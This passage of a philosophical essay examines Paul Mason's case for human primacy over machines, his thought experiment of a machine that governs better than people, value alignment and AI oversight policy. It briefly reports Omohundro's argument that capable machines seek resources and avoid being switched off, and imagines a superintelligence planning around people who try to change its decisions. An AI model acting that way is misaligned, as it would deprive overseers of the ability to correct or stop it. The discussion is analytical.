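Language doesn't separate people from machines any better. Models write fiction and argue from false premises on request, and according to a Prindle Institute article, a French literary prize removed an acclaimed novel from contention in September 2026 after accusations that AI had written much of it. Reversible choice doesn't separate them either, since a coding agent can try one approach, see a test fail and go back to another. Machines therefore meet Mason's definition if the important word in it is "reversible", but nobody has shown that they meet it if the important word is "conscious".

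Lifelong learning is a more convincing difference for now. Developers usually train a model, release it with its parameters fixed and later replace it with another. The model can use notes from earlier work, but it doesn't keep developing over a lifetime as a person does. This difference is real, but it comes from how companies build their products, and they could build them differently.

Mason counts the power to reject a hierarchy among the things that separate people from machines, and he doesn't want machines to have it. Maxwell reports that Mason considers it vital never to let AI become fully autonomous. Yet the machine in Mason's thought experiment, which asks by what right people control it, has already begun to question the hierarchy it lives in. So this power distinguishes people from machines only as long as people keep machines obedient, and it can't also justify keeping them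 obedient.

AI models still fail in ways that their intellectual achievements would not predict. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

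Mason's list includes only what other animals lack, so it leaves out seeing, which plenty of animals do as well as people, and other kinds of perception, as well as hunger, pain and fear. Anderson's wish for more on what people share with animals therefore looks more important in 2026 than when he reviewed the book.

### What is left if machines match the list

Mason told Huck, in *Paul Mason on robots, revolt & why capitalism is fucked*, that he wanted to defend "the primacy of human beings over machines". Basing that primacy on abilities is risky even without AI. Newborn babies can't do logic or reject a hierarchy, and some people with advanced dementia no longer can, but Mason wants rights that belong to everyone. He could say that these abilities belong to the species and that all its members share in them, even those who can't exercise them. A critic will then ask why belonging to the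 species should count for so much. Mason told RNZ that religion has an answer, because it holds that all people are sacred and equally valid. Secular people need another answer, and it isn't easy to find. Glaser, who reviewed the book, remarked that defining humanity is harder than defending it.

Mason includes consciousness, the obvious candidate, in his list, but a defender has to add the argument that machines lack it. His claim that computers only transform information doesn't show this, since a critic can describe neurons in the same way. In *AI and the false consciousness trap*, the economist Varoufakis (2026) argues that people who casually accept that bots are conscious help the owners of technology companies to extract huge rents and poison politics. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether a bot is conscious. Owners could also profit from the belief that bots aren't conscious,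 because nobody would owe wages or rest to bots that feel nothing.

Mason's argument for a shared history serves him better. Language models learned from an enormous body of human writing, much of it by people who wrote for readers they would never meet. This fits Marx's idea of alienation, in which people put their own abilities into an object that then confronts them as an outside power. But if culture is part of human nature, a model that has absorbed so much culture has acquired some of that nature, which complicates Mason's distinction. Tomasello's work suggests a reply. People developed language because they needed one another's help, while a model learned it from the written record without ever depending on anyone for food or care.

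That reply depends on people having something to lose, and here a defender has to go beyond what Mason says. O'Connell reviewed Mason's book together with *This Life*, in which the philosopher Martin Hägglund argues that people's lives and time have value because they are finite. A freelancer who botches a job may be unable to pay the rent, whereas an operator can stop a model, copy it and restart it, and it isn't clear that anything has gone badly for the model. Kurzweil hopes that people will one day be able to back themselves up too, which would reduce this difference but not remove it, because a person with a backup can still suffer. Mice can also suffer, so this difference from machines, unlike those on Mason's list, isn't unique to humans.

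## Why does Mason refuse to let a superior machine decide for people?

A machine might make better decisions about people's lives than they do, even if people and machines differ in what they can suffer. In the published extract, Mason asks readers to imagine a machine that needs no operator, reasons better than any person and would govern the country better than its present rulers do. He asks whether they would let it make all the important decisions in their lives, and whether they would change their behaviour to anticipate its decisions if that made them happier. He hopes they would scorn the idea. He then tells them to replace the word "machine" with "market", and says that millions of people have already accepted such an arrangement.

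### The machine and the market

Set out as premises and conclusions, the passage contains two arguments. One is about consistency:

1. People should refuse to hand the important decisions in their lives to a machine, even one that decides better than they do.
2. For three decades they have let the market make such decisions.
3. The market is like the machine in the ways that matter.
4. So they should refuse to let the market decide too.

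The other is a prediction:

1. Decades of market competition have produced a neoliberal self, a personality resigned to market outcomes.
2. People who are resigned to the market will also resign themselves to a machine with the same kind of authority.
3. So unless they recover a sense of their own agency, they will accept machine control.

Mason describes this personality in *Seven Reflexes of Resistance* (2020), his lecture on receiving a prize named after the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. He says the typical character of the 1990s was individualist, changeable, alert to market forces and fatalistic about them. According to O'Connell, the book has a short chapter on how governments and markets produced such people by bringing commerce into everything from tap water to dating. They also learned that attempts to improve society by design end in labour camps. Mason told Brooks that this has made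 people "eminently governable", a phrase he takes from Foucault, whom he otherwise blames for much of the left's anti-humanism.

The two arguments are in tension, because one depends on readers scorning the machine and the other on readers giving in to it. Mason can reply that nobody asked people whether they wanted to obey the market, and that they gave in one decision at a time, as they could with machines.

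The history Mason cites is a bigger problem for the prediction. He told Brooks that almost every generation before about 1776 was born into a controlling society, and that factory workers started out very oppressed, yet by 1880 skilled workers controlled the factories and kept that control until about the 1970s. Mason offers this as grounds for hope, but it also means that people submitted to authority long before neoliberalism, and that growing up under control doesn't stop them from resisting it later.

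Fromm's account of freedom may support the prediction better than the market does. In *Escape from Freedom*, as Mason summarises it, modern people are only partly free, feel powerless and look for a way back to certainty. A machine that was nearly always right would offer them that certainty. AI could also produce the resignation without the market. *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present and Future of Democracy* argues that AI changes the people who take part in collective decisions, including how they see themselves.

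The likeness between market and machine is also weaker than Mason needs, because a market has no goals. When bread becomes more expensive because wheat is scarce, nobody has decided that the poor should eat less, and the market doesn't plan against a government that subsidises bread. A superintelligence may have goals, and it could then plan around anyone who tried to change its decisions, so living under markets would be poor preparation for living under one. But designers can at least try to give a machine an aim and make it explain its decisions, which nobody can do with a market. A defender of markets will add that prices come from people's own choices about what to buy, although the rich have more influence on them.

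### Three reasons to refuse

Neither argument explains why people should refuse a better decision-maker. The thought experiment relies on the reader's scorn to make that case. Mason gives three reasons in different parts of his book and interviews.

The machine may have the wrong values. O'Connell reports that Mason draws here on the AI safety researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Omohundro's best-known argument is that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons, even without malice, to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both make success more likely. Mason concludes that programmers must give AI "socialising and humanising objectives", or a superhuman intelligence could "come to resemble a sociopath". O'Connell calls this a kind of magical thinking, common in Silicon Valley, in which AI will either redeem or destroy humanity. He also remarked in 2019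 that the people who work closest with AI tend to be wary of such grand claims. That remark now looks outdated, as Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which is just as suspicious of the grand claims, describes the people building the systems as the loudest prophets.

The owners of a superior machine may impose their own values. In the extract, Mason warns that if people don't take control of intelligent machines, the designers will build in the values of Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping. He had already warned, in a keynote speech in Berlin in November 2017, that people might end up in a digital feudalism, permanently dependent and close to slavery. The Noema essay takes this suspicion further, arguing that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI gain power by talking about a hypothetical catastrophe, because the talk draws attention away from displaced workers and corporate accountability.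 Mason can agree about the executives, but he can't treat the catastrophe as just a distraction, since he fears it himself. Preventing an AI from rebelling may also increase the danger from its owner, because an AI that faithfully did whatever its owner wanted would make that owner far more powerful.

Finally, even a benign machine would take away people's agency. Mason's refusal has to rest on this reason because he stipulates in his thought experiment that the machine governs better and that obeying it would make people happier.

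### A budget set by a machine

Suppose a town has £10 million to divide between home care for old people, buses and youth clubs. The council would spend £5 million on home care, £3 million on buses and £2 million on youth clubs. A computer system proposes moving £1 million from youth clubs to home care. It correctly predicts that its budget will prevent 40 hospital admissions a year, and that by the residents' own standards this outweighs the loss to the youth clubs. The town owns the system, anyone can inspect it and nobody can tamper with it.

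The system uses the residents' own values, and no owner has a separate interest in the result. The only reason to refuse its budget could be that the residents ought to make the decision themselves. That reason has to outweigh 40 hospital admissions a year. A woman who spends a fortnight on a ward after a fall could fairly ask why her neighbours' right to choose mattered more.

Mason has to show that it matters who decides, apart from how well people's lives go as a result. Pointing out that people value making their own decisions is not enough, because an accurate and well-meaning machine would already have taken this into account. It would leave a decision to the residents whenever the benefit of choosing outweighed the harm from their mistakes, and it would determine which decisions those were. If agency is just one part of a good life, the objection is only a complaint about the machine's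 values, and the example assumes that those values are good.

Mason also has to show how the machine differs from the people who already decide on others' behalf. Councillors now set the town's budget, with advice from accountants, and residents can vote the councillors out. Machine control, in Mason's sense, means that people have no effective say, so he might accept a system that residents could overrule or dismiss.

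After twenty years of good budgets, however, residents might hold that power only in theory. *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* (RealClearBooks, 2025) recalls a 1950 Isaac Asimov story in which four vast computers silently steer the world economy through unprecedented peace and prosperity. H. G. Wells imagined a world government with human rulers in a similar position, which Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, describes as a benign dictatorship under which the governed "will show their consent by silence". If residents never overruled the machine, it would be hard to tell whether this was because it was always right or because they had forgotten how.

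Mason's argument would be stronger if he asked where the residents' values come from. The example assumes that they already know how much a youth club is worth compared with home care, and that the system only has to measure their opinions. But people often find out what they think by arguing. A pensioner who hears a teenager describe spending every evening in a bus shelter may change her mind, and she may have had no settled opinion for the system to measure before that conversation. The Berggruen Institute's *When Intelligent Machines Enter Politics* similarly argues that legitimacy depends on a debate that weighs the well-being of the whole society before anyone decides. The need for debate fits Mason's belief that the human essence is to change ourselves, because a budget calculated from this year's values leaves no room for people to revise them.

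Mason's argument is a much stronger case for having people debate aims than for having them make every decision. Once the town has debated and decided how much buses matter, he has little reason to stop a machine from writing the timetable.

### Morphine, virtue and duty

A real system might not share the residents' values, so Mason also needs to say what values it should have. In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, Nyrup (2026) defines value alignment as the challenge of making AI systems pursue goals or encode values that in some sense match human ones. Mason's main example is a warning against utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He told Brooks that if people gave an AI this philosophy and asked it how to run society, it would invent an aerosol full of morphine and squirt it up their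 noses.

The example works against utilitarians who define happiness as pleasant feeling. Many other utilitarians value people getting what they want, and most people don't want to spend their lives sedated. But an AI with the goal of satisfying people's wants might find it easier to change those wants, so a subtler version of Mason's worry remains.

Mason prefers virtue ethics, the Aristotelian approach that judges conduct by the character and flourishing it expresses. Someone on permanent morphine exercises no judgement, courage or friendship and so isn't flourishing, however good they feel. The summary of his Greenbelt festival talk describes his goal as a "new virtue ethics based on resistance to machine control".

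In *Technology and the Virtues* (2018), the philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a further argument for this approach. A follower of Kant has to ask whether everyone could act in a proposed way, and a utilitarian has to estimate the consequences. Nobody can picture the results of an unfinished technology such as cyborg enhancement well enough to do either, so Vallor recommends developing good character instead. This is sensible advice for people who face unpredictable machines, but it gives them no reason to refuse a machine whose predictions are reliable, like the one that set the town's budget.

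Mason's own list of virtues is also meant for people. The seven "reflexes" in his Fromm lecture include audacity and toughness, by which he means the ability not to sympathise with fascists. An anti-fascist may need both, but a superintelligence that was audacious and able to withhold sympathy would be alarming. Mason accepts that every system of virtues is a product of its time. Aristotle wrote for the warlike elites of city states, and Mason expects his own list to last only until people have defeated the far right, solved climate change and stabilised the global system. Anyone trying to build virtues into an AI would therefore need a different list and a way to revise it.

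A choice between utilitarianism and virtue ethics also leaves out duty-based ethics, which holds that people have claims on one another that good results can't override. Mason needs something like it. Kant's principle that nobody may treat people merely as means forbids drugging them without their consent, however they would feel afterwards. It could also support a right to take part in decisions about one's own life, which the residents need to refuse a better budget. The political philosopher John Rawls offers another argument for such a right. He asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and thought they would guarantee everyone equal political liberties, including the vote. On that view, the residents have a claim to decide their budget even if they decide it badly.

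Mason's remarks on morphine and Aristotle concern only the choice of an ethics. Value alignment also requires developers to make a model act on its values in situations that its training didn't cover. Some experiments at Anthropic suggest that teaching reasons helps. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved but the results of separate audits did not. These findings offer some hope of giving a machine good character, although Aristotle, who thought that people become virtuous by practising,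 might have expected the practice cases to help more.

Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So success on one test is a weak reason to trust a virtuous machine to govern a country. As long as developers can't tell how far a model's good character extends, people have a practical reason to keep control, whatever they think about agency.

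### Airport jokes and public ownership

Mason made most of his practical proposals between 2017 and 2020, and many concern information and ownership. In Nesta's 2018 interview *Paul Mason on post-capitalism and human rights in the digital age*, he called for a human right to know which algorithms are operating on us and what they are intended to do. He also wanted governments to use competition law against the technology monopolies. He told Bellver in *Entrevista a Paul Mason* (2018) that the price of what Google, Amazon and Facebook sell would collapse if regulators really applied the rules.

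Mason suggested to Nesta that where a monopoly is natural, the public could own its most important part. Social media data are useful only if a company can tell whose they are. A public register of digital identities, with guarantees against surveillance, would give the public some power over Facebook without nationalising it, because the company would need the register to identify its users. By 2019 he also wanted people to control their own data and wanted information monopolies to become non-profit companies or public utilities, as he told Big Issue North. He suggested to Brooks that the law limit nudging, the use of behavioural economics to steer people's choices.

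He also recommends small acts of refusal. In the Fromm lecture, he compares an algorithmically controlled society to an airport, where passengers willingly submit to such control. As more of life comes to resemble the security gate, he wants people to make jokes, get angry and become unpredictable, "within limits". He urges customers at the sandwich chain Pret a Manger to talk to the staff as human beings instead of following the company's script. He told Brooks that the whole shift could lose pay if a mystery customer caught one worker not smiling. Huck reports that Mason expects such acts to grow into a wider socialist project.

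The airport is an awkward example. Most passengers want everyone else to go through the gate, and someone who jokes about bombs there holds up the whole queue. Passengers also submit to the machine for one purpose, under laws that a parliament can change, so their position is closer to the town's revocable budget system than to surrender.

These remedies look inadequate against a superhuman AI with goals of its own. A right to know what an algorithm is meant to do helps little if its engineers don't fully understand what it does, a difficulty Big Issue North mentions in presenting Mason's case. Breaking up a company would spread control of AI among more owners without making any of their systems safer. Public ownership wouldn't correct a machine's goals either. A machine that can predict people's next moves may also learn to predict their jokes. Mason's programme suits the danger from owners,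 who need customers and have to obey the law. In the extract he also demands human control of intelligent machines, but to control a superintelligence, someone would have to be able to test it, restrict it and switch it off before it could stop them.

Britain's government has since made a similar demand. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office published the statement as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would do more about a dangerous superintelligence than a public register of identities. But ownership is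 not one of the compact's four subjects, so Mason could still ask which humans would be in control.

spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026) mocked Burnham for wanting to save the world from a killer AI "that doesn't exist". Whatever force that has against Burnham, it misses Mason's thought experiment, in which the machine kills nobody and runs the country well.
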